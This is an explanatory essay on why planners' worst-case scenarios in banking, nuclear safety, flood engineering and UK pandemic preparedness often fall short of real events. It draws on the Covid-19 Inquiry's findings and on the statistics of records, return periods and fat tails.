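# Why institutional worst-case scenarios are seldom bad enough

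## What institutional worst-case scenarios are and how they are made

An institutional worst-case scenario is the most severe event that an organisation formally plans, builds or tests against. Bank supervisors devise one to test whether lenders could survive a deep recession. Health ministries do the same for epidemics, engineers for floods and earthquakes, and, more recently, developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) for misuse and loss of control. In each case somebody chooses the event, which sets the limit of what the institution will prepare for, but something worse can still happen. The banking crisis of 2008 and the Covid-19 pandemic both fell outside what the responsible institutions had prepared for. The 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant also exceeded what the reactors' designers had allowed for "in several respects",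 according to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*.

### The main terms

A worst case is easy to define when something physical limits the harm. The Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks* (2023), which grew out of an expert panel convened in 2010, gives the example of an air crash, where the number of passengers killed on one aeroplane cannot exceed the capacity of an Airbus A380, the largest airliner in service. This limit covers only passengers on a single aeroplane, and a collision between two airliners or a crash into a crowded street could kill more people. Natural hazards have no such limit. The panel gave the example of tsunami height, for which any practical maximum depends on expert judgement and assumptions.

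A *stress test* is a calculation of what a bank or other system would lose in a specified bad scenario. A household runs one when it works out whether it could still pay the mortgage if the interest rate doubled and one earner lost a job. Bank supervisors usually want the scenario to be "severe but plausible", which is open to wide interpretation.

The *design basis* of a structure or plant is the set of events that rules require it to withstand. A lift rated for eight people has a design basis of eight people, and a ninth passenger is "beyond design basis". The lift will probably still carry nine people safely because engineers add margins, but its rating doesn't guarantee this. An event that goes past a design limit or a planning scenario is an *exceedance*.

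The British government uses the term *reasonable worst-case scenario* for the challenging yet plausible version of a risk that it plans for. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". A traveller who allows two hours for a fifty-minute drive to the airport is planning on the same principle. She allows for roadworks and a burst tyre but deliberately excludes a closed motorway.

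The *tail* is the rare, extreme end of a range of possible outcomes, such as the few journeys to work in a year that take three times as long as usual. In a *fat tail*, extremes are far more likely, and far larger, than the bell-shaped normal distribution implies. Adult height has a thin tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, while wealth has a fat one, since plenty of people are a thousand times as rich. Assuming a normal distribution when the tail is fat makes extreme losses look far too unlikely. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, calculated in his 2009 speech *Why banks failed the stress test* that under a normal distribution a daily loss of 7.26 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) should happen about once in 13.7 billion years, roughly the age of the universe. A bank that suffers such a loss should first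 suspect that it assumed the wrong distribution.

A *return period* is the average time between events of at least a given size. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, even if one happened the year before. A house that such a flood would reach has about a 26% chance of being flooded at least once during a thirty-year mortgage.

### Why there must be a limit, and why it is not a forecast

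A sea wall has to stop at some height. A hospital can keep only so many spare beds, because beds that stand empty in ordinary years cost money that could have been spent on other patients. A bank's capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer, and to survive every imaginable loss a bank would have to operate without any borrowed money, including deposits. Heather Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, accepted that elected politicians must weigh preparation for an event that may never happen against everything else they could fund. Somebody therefore has to choose a level of protection, such as a wall height or a number of beds, and needs a specific event to base it on.

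A shared scenario also lets people compare risks and coordinate. The UK government (2024) requires a reasonable worst case for every risk on its list so that officials do not compare the best case of one with the worst case of another. This only partly works because, as the Government Office for Science pointed out, a "worst-case" flood and a "worst-case" tornado may differ greatly in likelihood despite sharing a label. Probabilistic assessment avoids the problem by estimating the chances of many levels of loss, but it needs data and models that planners often lack.

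The Cabinet Office, which coordinates British emergency planning, describes its scenarios as "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen". In the current pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill, but the UK government adds that the true share could be higher or lower. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2010) records that the swine flu outbreak of 2009 was less severe than the worst case officials had planned for. Under pressure, people can easily mistake a reasonable worst case for a forecast. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the swine flu response in 2010, worried about this, and Hallett shares her unease.

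A single event worse than the planned scenario therefore does not prove that the planners made a mistake. A town that builds for the 100-year flood has accepted a 1% chance each year that a flood will overtop its defences. The planners were wrong if such floods happen much more often than the stated chance, or if the damage beyond the limit is of a kind nobody had considered.

### Three traditions

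The oldest of the modern traditions comes from nuclear power. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated reactors, published a study of what a very bad accident might do. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that the study estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage if a reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. The AEC called the probability "exceedingly low" based on a poll of experts, but admitted that nobody knew what it was.

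The AEC's 1962 rules on where to build reactors rested on a milder event, the *maximum credible accident*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, defines this as an accident that would expose the public to at least as much radiation as any other credible accident. According to the history in the NRC's *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions*, regulators assumed a substantial meltdown in which all the noble gases, half the iodine and 1% of the solid material in the core escaped at once into the containment building. They also assumed that the building would hold, although the AEC's own study had described five years earlier what would follow if it failed.

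In 1966 reviewers of two large new plants recognised that a molten core might have enough energy to breach the containment. The AEC responded mainly by demanding more reliable emergency cooling, so that a meltdown would no longer be credible. An industry body went further and maintained that "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur" (quoted in Wellock).

The industry commonly used the phrase "maximum credible accident" until the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, as Mounfield notes, but regulation came to centre on its successor, the *design-basis accident*. The NRC uses this term for a serious event that engineers do not expect within a plant's lifetime but must still design the safety equipment to handle. Limited damage to the fuel is acceptable, but radiation beyond the site must stay within set limits. Regulators put anything worse in a separate class of severe accidents, for which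 they historically wrote few direct requirements because they judged such accidents too improbable. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer objected that the choice of design-basis accidents was arbitrary, and proposed analysing a whole spectrum of accidents with a probability and a consequence for each.

Bank stress testing is younger, and its origin is harder to date. Haldane found an early mention in a technical note of 1996. Banks already had a statistic, value at risk, for estimating how much they could lose if tomorrow turned out to be "a relatively bad day". By 1989, JP Morgan's chairman wanted that estimate every afternoon. Stress tests dealt with much worse days. They became more common after the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) failed in September 1998, and public authorities did at least as much as the banks to spread them. By 2001 the International Monetary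 Fund was publishing its own methods.

Britain's national risk assessment dates from 2005, the year after Parliament passed the Civil Contingencies Act. The full assessment is classified, but since 2008 the government has published a shorter version, the National Risk Register. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July 2026. Hallett reports that officials did not commission the first external review of the security assessment's overall method until January 2021, a year into the pandemic.

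### From a list of dangers to an approved scenario

Banks, engineers and governments follow much the same steps to make a worst-case scenario, though they name the steps differently. They list the kinds of event, set the severity of each, model the damage, compare it with the defences, approve and publish the result, and later revise it. The papers released by the Covid-19 Inquiry show the British version in some detail.

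In the UK, government departments first look for risks in their own fields, such as floods for the environment ministry and disease for the health ministry. To be included in the national assessment, a risk generally needs evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the coming year or, for an attack, credible evidence that somebody has the intent and the means and that the country is vulnerable. Officials also try to avoid including several scenarios with similar consequences, so one scenario often represents a group of similar events. Risks that fail these tests go onto a list of "risks under review", as do those with too little evidence to assess. A poorly understood danger can therefore be left out of the assessment for years. The 2019 assessment contained about 130 risks, and the public register of 2026 has 95.

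Next the department responsible for a risk decides how bad its scenario should be. It consults its chief scientific adviser, other departments, the intelligence agencies and industry, and draws on data and historical precedent. For river flooding, the UK government currently assumes a two-week event in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. Evidence narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, and the House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* calls the reasonable worst case a subjective judgement, somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one.

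The next step is to estimate the damage. A bank's analysts estimate how many loans would go unpaid if house prices fell and unemployment rose, and a nuclear engineer estimates the radiation dose a leak would cause at the site fence. British officials score each scenario from zero to five on seven dimensions of harm, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. In the version that the UK Parliament's committee examined, each extra point meant ten times the impact. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), the department that owns a risk assesses its impact and likelihood, so the department that writes a scenario is also the first to score it. Under the method that the UK government disclosed to the inquiry, officials could note that a storm makes river flooding more likely, or that heavy snow would worsen a fuel shortage, but they scored each event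 only on its own.

A worst-case scenario has a practical effect when someone compares it with the defences. A supervisor checks whether a bank's capital would still be above the required minimum after the losses, and an engineer checks whether the water would rise above the top of the wall. In Britain, a risk's position on a grid of likelihood and impact helps determine whether it gets its own plan or is covered by generic arrangements. One department leads on each risk. A UK parliamentary committee found that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that ran the process, had no power to formally audit the departments' preparations.

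Independent expert groups review the scenarios, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser reviews the compiled assessment, and committees of officials and ministers approve it. The UK government revises the assessment on a cycle that has varied from one year to several, often in response to events. For the 2026 register, it added a "digital resilience failure" after the global IT outage of July 2024 and included lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Scores can also change without a disaster. Officials raised the loss of drinking water to the highest impact level after further study of its effects on essential services.

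### Five ways to be too mild

A scenario can become too mild at any of these steps, and the kind of error depends on the step. For example, a town near the coast might have prepared for its river to rise four metres.

Suppose planners have prepared for a river to rise four metres. They may have chosen the wrong kind of event, and the flood comes from the sea instead. They may have underestimated its size, and the river rises five metres. They may have predicted the size correctly but underestimated the damage, because a four-metre rise floods an electricity substation and the pumps and telephones stop working. They may have relied too much on the emergency response, if the crews live on the far side of a bridge that closes in a flood. Or they may be too slow to revise the scenario, if four metres was a reasonable figure when engineers chose it but builders have since paved the fields upstream.

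Faith in the response is perhaps the hardest of these for an institution to notice in itself, because it lies in the assumption that safeguards fail separately. Wellock describes a dispute that began in 1969 over whether a reactor's emergency shutdown system might fail when a routine fault required it. The manufacturer, General Electric, put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put them between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Much of what the low figure left out was *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several safeguards at once. Such a failure had already happened at a reactor in West Germany, where a shared manufacturing defect disabled the shutdown relays.

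Each error needs a different remedy. A higher river wall does not stop flooding from the sea, and a better list of dangers does not keep a pump running without electricity. In practice, the errors also occur together. Hallett found several flaws in British risk assessment before Covid-19, including reliance on a single pandemic scenario, neglect of how one emergency sets off others, and a weak connection between assessing a risk and planning for it.

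## Kinds of disaster left off the list: pandemic planning before Covid-19

From 2005 onwards, the UK's national assessments ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him in a note, which Hallett quotes, that it was the government's highest risk. They put the chance of a pandemic at 3% in any year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and the reasonable worst case at 750,000 deaths. The UK later registered somewhat more than 200,000 deaths involving Covid-19, so the planners' figure was, if anything, too high. Hallett nevertheless concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". The fault lay in the list of events, which included a catastrophic influenza pandemic but only a small outbreak of any other disease.

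### Two scenarios and the space between them

Before 2020 the assessments had two scenarios for infectious disease in humans: an influenza pandemic and an "emerging infectious disease", meaning a new or newly recognised infection other than influenza. Hallett compares the figures from three successive assessments, in which "casualties" are people harmed but not killed.

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Other infection: deaths | Other infection: casualties |
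|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

Planners calculated the influenza figures by assuming that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die. With 30 million ill, this gives 750,000 deaths, and with 32.8 million it gives 820,000. The figure rose in 2019 because the population was larger, not because planners assumed a deadlier virus.

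Covid-19 fell between the two scenarios. The UK Health Security Agency's first *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) puts British deaths in the first six months at about 51,000. That is about 255 times the 200 deaths in the 2019 scenario for a disease other than influenza, and the eventual toll was about a thousand times the scenario's figure.

Planners calculated the influenza deaths as if nobody would do anything to slow the virus. The Covid-19 deaths happened despite lockdowns and, from December 2020, vaccination, and nobody knows exactly how many people the disease would have killed unchecked. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show that the influenza scenario was several times too harsh. For the emerging disease, planners assumed that the response would succeed completely. This difference in assumptions explains part of the gap between 200 deaths in that scenario and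 820,000 in the influenza one.

### How the middle disappeared

The likelihood threshold for entering the assessment was already very low in 2014 and 2016, at a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years. A coronavirus pandemic would surely have passed it had anyone estimated its probability. But in February 2013 the health department's Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens had advised that an outbreak like the 2002–03 one of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) was likely, and had declined to estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The assessment had no obvious place for a danger without an estimated probability, which may help to explain why it included the SARS-sized outbreak but not the larger one.

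Under the 2019 method that the UK government disclosed to the inquiry, a steering group also asked whether a proposed scenario had consequences that no other risk captured, or was significantly more likely than risks with similar consequences. A coronavirus pandemic would have done badly on both questions, because it would fill hospitals and empty workplaces much as influenza would, and experts considered influenza more likely. The rule is a sensible way to avoid duplicates, but it sorts events by the harm they do, and two diseases that do similar harm may need quite different measures to stop them.

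This way of sorting followed from the assessment's intended use. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) uses the highest level of each kind of harm in any scenario as a planning assumption, so that local planners can prepare for the harm whatever its cause. For deaths spread over weeks or months, the assumption is 820,000, from influenza, compared with 3,000 for severe cold and snow. Officials described the evidence behind the assumption as "firm". A planner can use the figure to estimate roughly how much mortuary space to find, but not to decide whether to build laboratories for mass testing or how to quarantine travellers.

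The Cabinet Office warned in the same document that letting one scenario stand for a group "can mask cumulative risk". It gave the example that an outbreak of foot and mouth disease may be unlikely, but the chance of an outbreak of at least one of the many exotic animal diseases is much higher. The point also applies to human disease. The entry on emerging infections lists Ebola, mosquito-borne viruses and a new sexually transmitted infection as possible variations, but not a coronavirus pandemic.

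The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) relied only on data from the SARS outbreak to estimate how large the emerging disease outbreak would be. Hallett calls this a significant error because it implied that a new infection other than influenza would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic. Planners had modelled influenza on the 1918 pandemic, but they modelled everything else on an outbreak that public health workers had managed to stop. Officials gave the entry a "low confidence" rating and wrote that a different pathogen, including an airborne one, might not behave like its predecessors, but this uncertainty did not affect the figure of 200 deaths.

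That figure also depended on the assumption that basic contact tracing (finding and monitoring the people a patient may have infected) would control the outbreak. Officials made this assumption even though their one-page summary describes an airborne disease that spreads rapidly from person to person, "making contact tracing difficult". The summary does not state the assumption, which Hallett found in the detailed scenario.

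DHSC was mainly responsible for noticing the gap, because the Cabinet Office (2024) left new risks to the department whose field they fell in, and DHSC wrote both disease scenarios. The devolved governments could have provided a check, but they mostly copied the national assessment. The Scottish Government published the only edition of its assessment in 2018, with Scottish population figures in place of British ones. Wales had no risk register of its own, and Northern Ireland did not update its assessment between 2013 and January 2020.

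### The other flaws

Reliance on a single scenario was the first of five flaws that Hallett identified. Another was that planners prepared to cope with a pandemic's effects and gave little thought to preventing them. The 2019 influenza scenario left out countermeasures because, according to a note in it, their effect would depend on the virus and was hard to predict. Leaving them out is a defensible way to arrive at a severe figure, but over time planners came to treat the illness and deaths as inevitable. Hancock called this a failure of "doctrine", and his predecessor Jeremy Hunt agreed. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He believed officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that a country also needs a practical plan for when everything else fails.

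In October 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had written to the prime minister, David Cameron, that departments used the risk assessment fairly well to handle emergencies and clear up afterwards, but unevenly to prevent them. He repeated this to officials twice in 2014, and later told the inquiry that he had been "beginning to sound like a broken record". In March 2017 the board overseeing the next assessment noted that supporting prevention was admirable but should not make the document less agile.

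Officials also divided the measures that Covid-19 would require between the two scenarios. For influenza, they asked for stockpiled medicines, extra hospital capacity and plans for managing large numbers of deaths. For the emerging disease, which they expected to harm about 2,000 people, they asked for contact tracers and quarantine facilities. In 2020 the country needed contact tracing for an epidemic of millions, but officials had not asked for tracing on that scale in either scenario.

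Even for the smaller scenario, the government had done less planning than the assessments suggested. Between 2008 and 2019 they repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked for the plan, but the government could not produce one. The inquiry received only the Health Protection Agency's interim SARS plan from December 2003 and a 2014 plan for Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, which Public Health England had written for its own staff. Hallett was "not satisfied" that a UK-wide plan had ever existed.

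The third flaw she identified was the neglect of domino effects. The influenza entry of 2019 mentions that severe cold or a failure of the electricity network could coincide with a pandemic, and that almost every sector would be short of staff, but officials had not assessed the damage that the government's own response might do. Closing businesses to slow a virus reduces incomes, and the government then borrows to support people and may later have less to spend on health care. Between February and April 2020 British GDP fell by 25%, the largest drop on record. In April 2022 a cross-government board attributed the fall partly to lockdown and called the lack of any assessment of such measures a "significant gap". This flaw partly grew out of the neglect of prevention, because planners who left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario had no reason to study their side effects.

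In July 2019 Patrick Vallance, who succeeded Walport, wrote to Katharine Hammond, the director of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, warning that the method did not capture linked risks well enough. She agreed that this was something to explore. Less than six months later, doctors in Wuhan were treating the first known cluster of Covid-19 patients.

The fourth flaw Hallett identified was that planners had thought too narrowly about who would suffer. They considered age and existing illness, but mostly overlooked poverty and other social conditions. The detailed influenza scenario contained only a short section on vulnerable groups. Clare Bambra and Michael Marmot, the inquiry's experts on health inequality, found that the UK had entered the pandemic with depleted public services and declining health among its poorest people. The same virus will kill more people in a country in that condition,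 so planners who consider only the virus underestimate the danger.

The fifth flaw was the weak link between assessing a risk and being able to respond to it. Hallett proposes that planners start with a danger and build what they need to prevent it or respond to it, then start from the laboratories, staff and money they have and recalculate how bad the danger would be. The risk from a new virus is smaller in a country that can test and isolate people on a large scale. Under the old method, building that capacity would not have changed the influenza figure, because the calculation ignored countermeasures.

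### The case for the planners

Hammond told the inquiry that no government could reasonably plan for everything. The British system was supposed to use a few well-chosen risks to identify useful capabilities, and then adapt these quickly to whatever happened. Her secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity" to prepare several pandemic scenarios, because that would have taken too many people. The planners' focus on influenza also matched the advice of experts throughout the Western world, who considered it the greatest large-scale threat to health, and Hallett accepts that it still is.

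Limited capacity is a reasonable argument against adding a dozen pandemic scenarios, but a weaker one against adding a single scenario. The 2019 assessment already covered about 130 risks, including emerging infections, and officials could have built on that entry to describe a much larger outbreak. Influenza's top ranking was a good reason to prepare for it before anything else, but it does not settle whether the assessments should have included other pandemics. Hallett considers it rational that they contained both an influenza pandemic and a smaller outbreak like SARS, but she objects that they excluded the other possibilities.

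Adapting existing plans is harder to judge. It can work when the actual danger resembles the one planned for, and some influenza preparations, such as those for staff absence, were relevant to Covid-19. But Hallett found that the government "virtually abandoned" its 2011 influenza strategy, which was supposed to be flexible enough for other pandemics, when it first encountered the new virus.

Several witnesses and government departments instead defended themselves by calling Covid-19 a "black swan". The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb introduced this term in 2007 for a catastrophic event so far outside experience that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. If Covid-19 was such an event, leaving it off the list was not a mistake.

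Hallett rejected the claim because the recent outbreaks of SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. The government's 2019 assessment supports her. Officials wrote in its entry on emerging diseases that a new respiratory coronavirus could form part of a global outbreak, which they expected to begin abroad and reach the UK before anyone had identified it. In the influenza entry, they added that pandemics "significantly more serious" than their worst case were possible. They had therefore considered a coronavirus arriving from abroad and, separately, a pandemic worse than the one they planned for.

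Officials had reasons to think a contained outbreak more likely. SARS and MERS had shown that dangerous coronaviruses could emerge, but also that health workers could contain them, and in 2019 this looked like real evidence that an outbreak would be small. Nobody could have known when the next virus would appear or how deadly it would be. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, told the inquiry that "surprises occur" however much planning a government does. But a reasonable worst case is meant to be worse than the likely outcome, and a coronavirus that escaped containment was a plausible version of a risk officials had already identified.

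### The same choice in the United States

American planners also took influenza as their model. A working draft of the *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015) defines its "human pandemic outbreak" as severe pandemic influenza that makes a quarter of the population ill. Its best estimate is that influenza pandemics of any severity occur 0.033 times a year, or about once in thirty years, close to the British figure of 3%.

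The Americans divided pandemics into mild, middling and severe cases and gave each its own probability, which gives planners a more accurate picture of how severity varies than the single British worst case does. In the draft, a given pandemic has a one in ten chance of being severe, so a severe one should occur about once in 300 years. But all the cases were influenza, and a range of severities for one disease does not show what a different disease would require.

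The US health department ran a large exercise called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019, months before Covid-19 appeared. The exercise again imagined a new influenza virus, which travellers brought home from China and which killed 586,000 Americans. It revealed confusion about which agencies were in charge and difficulty obtaining protective equipment, and both problems returned in 2020. So a scenario about the wrong disease can still expose weaknesses that many emergencies share. It is less likely to reveal that something needed only for the actual disease is missing, such as a test for a virus that no laboratory has yet seen.

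### What has changed since

The Royal Academy of Engineering delivered its external review of the assessment method in September 2021. *Building resilience*, its summary of the lessons for a wider readership, recommends considering a range of scenarios, looking for links between risks and paying less attention to likelihood. Hallett agreed about likelihood, because estimates for rare events are poor and an improbable disaster is just as destructive when it happens. Planners still need some way to choose among countless possible disasters. The Academy wanted impact and the ability to respond to count for more, but it did not propose dropping likelihood altogether.

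The government broadened its pandemic and emerging-disease scenarios in the classified assessment of 2022. The public register also grew, from 38 risks in 2020 to 89 in 2023, but officials had not necessarily thought of new dangers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, points out in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* that many of the entries had previously appeared only in the confidential version.

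Hallett recommended in July 2024 that the UK's governments move away from single worst-case scenarios. In the House of Commons the following January, a minister accepted the call for a better approach (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In July 2025, the UK government (2025) described new panels of outside experts who challenge the assessments, and software for examining how risks connect. It also promised a review, starting in late 2025, of how to refer to additional scenarios "more prominently". This is more modest than Hallett's recommendation, because a department could mention a second scenario prominently and still plan only for the first. A pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering comes closer to what she recommended, because it examines the country's ability to respond to a broader range of events.

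In March 2026 the government replaced the 2011 influenza strategy with a new one, which drew on early findings from Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, held in autumn 2025. *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*, from the health estates managers' association HEFMA, puts the investment behind the new strategy at around £1 billion. The full report on the exercise is due in winter 2026, according to *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026), a notice from the Association of Directors of Public Health (ADPH).

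DHSC's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* organises preparation by how an infection spreads. The UK government has undertaken to prepare and test response plans for five main routes: through the air, through blood or sex, by touch, through food and water, and by carriers such as mosquitoes. This improves on a list of diseases, which can never be complete, because almost any infection must spread by one of a few routes. But influenza and Covid-19 are both respiratory diseases, so a respiratory plan written with only influenza in mind could repeat the mistake made before Covid-19. Planners also need to vary their assumptions about how soon patients become infectious, how many die, and whether a treatment exists.

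A coronavirus pandemic now has its own entry in UKHSA's first risk assessment, published in June 2026, but the worst case is roughly a repeat of Covid-19. The imagined virus is about as severe and infectious as the one that caused Covid-19, and it kills 100,000 people in the first year. SARS killed about one in ten of the people known to have caught it, and a virus that combined that death rate with the spread of Covid-19 would be far worse. UKHSA also assumes that developers will have a vaccine ready for use in around three months. In 2020 this took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome. Faster development may well be possible now, but the assumption makes the scenario milder than the pandemic it is based on.

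Two official assessments, published within five weeks of each other, also differ in how they treat "Disease X", the World Health Organization's name for an unknown disease. UKHSA left it out because it considered its method unsuitable for an entirely hypothetical threat, and expected that any such disease would probably resemble one of its existing scenarios. The UK government made Disease X its leading example of a pandemic in the guide to the July 2026 register, rating its impact as catastrophic and its chance of occurring within five years as 5–25%.

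Despite the wider name, the guide keeps the old assumption that up to half the population falls ill. The Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, an undated entry from an earlier edition of the online register, combines that share with the 2011 strategy's 2.5% death rate to estimate up to 840,000 deaths. The scenario still leaves out countermeasures, and a novel coronavirus appears only as a variation on an "influenza-like illness". But the Cabinet Office now asks for contact tracing and testing that can expand to the scale of a pandemic, which its 2019 influenza entry did not.

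UKHSA scores the impact of other emerging infections, including Ebola and Nipah virus, as minor to limited. It explains that this depends partly on early detection and an effective response. The 2019 figure of 200 deaths similarly depended on contact tracing, but that assumption was not visible to the reader. In its bird flu scenario, where 500 people die before the outbreak comes under control, UKHSA directs planners to the influenza pandemic entry in case control fails. It has no larger version of the Ebola and Nipah scenarios to direct them to.

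## Setting severity from past records

Many institutions decide what kind of event to prepare for, then set the scenario's severity by the worst one on record. British planners, for example, based the size of their influenza scenario on the 1918 pandemic and the size of their emerging-disease scenario on SARS. This method is attractive because an event that has already happened is certainly possible, and nobody can accuse the planner of making it up.

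Taleb named the weakness of this approach the *Lucretius problem*. In a passage from *Antifragile* (2012) that Value Investing World (2020) reproduces, he describes risk managers who treat the worst recession, war or interest-rate move in history as the worst that can happen. They overlook that this event was worse than anything on record before it. Anyone who had used the same method a year earlier would have prepared for too little. Taleb took the name from the Roman poet Lucretius, whom he credits with the remark that a fool believes the tallest mountain in the world is the tallest he has seen. In the gentler original, which Rickard (2023) quotes in *The Lucretius Problem*, a river looks enormous to someone who has never seen a bigger one.

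Econlib (2018), an economics website, gives a version of the argument that needs no statistics. If the worst possible event has already happened, the record matches it, and if it hasn't, the record falls short. The record can therefore underestimate the worst possible event but never overestimate it. But a planner designing a sea wall, which may have to last only fifty years, also needs to know how likely a worse flood is in that time and how much worse it would be.

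### How likely the record is to fall

Suppose an engineer has the highest flood from each of the past *n* years and is designing something to last *m* years. Suppose also that the years are independent and identically distributed, which means that each year's flood is a fresh draw from the same range of possibilities, like repeated throws of the same dice. Put all *n* + *m* years in a row. One of them contains the highest flood, and since nothing distinguishes one year from another, each has the same chance of being that year. *m* of the years lie in the future, so the chance that the future beats the record is

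*m* / (*n* + *m*).

If a structure must last 50 years and is designed for the worst event in 100 years of records, the chance of a worse event during its life is 50/150, or one in three, assuming the hazard stays constant. With 25 years of records the chance is two in three, and with 200 years it is still one in five.

Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, notes that the chance of exceeding a past maximum does not depend on how fat the distribution's tail is. It is the same for river levels, share prices and epidemics, as long as conditions do not change from year to year.

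*The Theory of Exceedances* (Rich, 1968) derived a more general formula for NASA, which had to consider whether wind might blow over a rocket on its launch pad. The strongest wind in 17 years of measurements at Cape Kennedy was 62 knots, and the chance that the next four years would bring no stronger wind was 17/21, or 81%. The third-strongest wind was 59 knots, and the chance that all four years would stay below that speed was only 51%. Designing for 59 knots instead of 62 would therefore have raised the risk of a wind stronger than the design speed from 19% to 49%.

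The old record may be exceeded more than once. In the example with 100 years of data and a 50-year structure, Rich's formula gives an 11% chance that at least two of the future years are worse than the record. Rich acknowledges that her method also has a limit. For a wind of 63 knots, just above anything in the data, she could say only that the chance of staying below it was at least 81%, because counting past years does not show how much safer a structure would be if it could withstand one more knot.

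New records also become rarer with time. The chance that year *n* sets one is 1/*n*, as Sabhapandit (2019) explains in *Extremes and Records*. A century of measurements should therefore contain about five records on average, counting the first year, and the next century should add fewer than one. People living late in a long series may never see the record broken and can easily mistake it for a natural limit.

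### Return periods over a lifetime

Engineers often design for a return period rather than for the worst event on record. In the 1960s, the US government chose the 100-year flood as the basis of its national flood insurance programme. According to the US Geological Survey's *100-Year flood* (2010), officials considered this a fair balance between protecting the public and avoiding overly strict regulation.

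An event with a return period of *T* years has a chance of 1/*T* each year, so the chance of avoiding it in any one year is 1 − 1/*T*. The chance of avoiding it for *L* years in a row is that number multiplied by itself *L* times. The chance of at least one such event in the lifetime of a structure is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/*T*)^*L*.

A structure that stands for 50 years has about a 39% chance of experiencing at least one event as severe as the 100-year event. An owner who wants to keep that lifetime risk to 10% or less has to design for roughly the 475-year event, and for a risk of 1%, the nearly 5,000-year event.

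The 39% is higher than the one in three that came from 100 years of data because the worst flood in a given century may, by chance, be one that comes every 300 years on average, or every 40, rather than the 100-year flood. The same formula gives a 37% chance that a century passes without a 100-year flood. An engineer who treats the highest flood in such a record as the 100-year flood will build too low, and she cannot detect the error from the data.

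Statisticians reduce this element of luck by fitting a curve to all the yearly maxima instead of relying on the largest, but the result is still an estimate. USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* gives the example of the Big Piney River, where hydrologists are 90% sure that the 100-year level lies between 20.6 and 22.85 feet. A levee built to the middle of that range could be a foot too low to stop a 100-year flood.

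### How far beyond the limit

The chance of exceeding the past record is the same for thin and fat tails, but the likely size of the excess is very different. The standard model of a fat tail is the *Pareto distribution*, or power law, in which the chance of exceeding a size *x* is proportional to 1/*x*^*a*. With a lower exponent *a*, large events become rare more slowly, so the tail is fatter. In Taleb's example, one person in 250 has more than $2 million, one in 1,000 has more than $4 million and one in 4,000 has more than $8 million. Each doubling of the threshold divides the number of people above it by four, so *a* is 2.

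Now set a limit *u* and look only at the events above it. Among these, the chance of exceeding a larger size *x* is (*u*/*x*)^*a*, which is again a Pareto distribution, this time starting at *u*. When *a* is greater than 1, its mean is

∫ *x* · *a* *u*^*a* *x*^(−*a*−1) d*x*, taken from *u* to infinity, = *u* · *a*/(*a* − 1).

Suppose an insurer can pay claims of up to £10 million from one storm. If *a* is 3, the average storm that exceeds this limit costs £15 million. If *a* is 1.5, it costs £30 million. If the insurer then raised its reserve to £20 million, fewer storms would exceed the limit, but those that did would cost £60 million on average, still three times the limit. With *a* at 1.5 and the original £10 million limit, half the storms that exceed it cost less than £16 million, and a few enormous ones pull the average up. An insurer that has survived two or three of the smaller ones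 has therefore learned little about how much the next could cost.

With a thin tail, by contrast, cases beyond an extreme value exceed it only slightly on average. If men's heights follow a normal distribution with a mean of 175 centimetres and a standard deviation of 7, a man of 203 centimetres is four standard deviations above the mean. Men taller than that average a little under 205 centimetres, so a doorway built for the 203-centimetre man would be too low for them by less than 2 centimetres on average.

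The two kinds of tail also differ in how fast the largest value grows as data accumulate. Sabhapandit shows that the largest of *N* values grows roughly as *N*^(1/*a*) for a power law, but only as √(2 ln *N*) for a normal distribution. The table compares the two.

| Tail | Average event beyond the limit | Typical record after 1,000 years, compared with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, *a* = 1.5 | 3 times the limit | 4.6 times as large |
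| Power law, *a* = 3 | 1.5 times the limit | 2.2 times as large |
| Normal, limit at 4 standard deviations | 1.06 times the limit | about a quarter larger |
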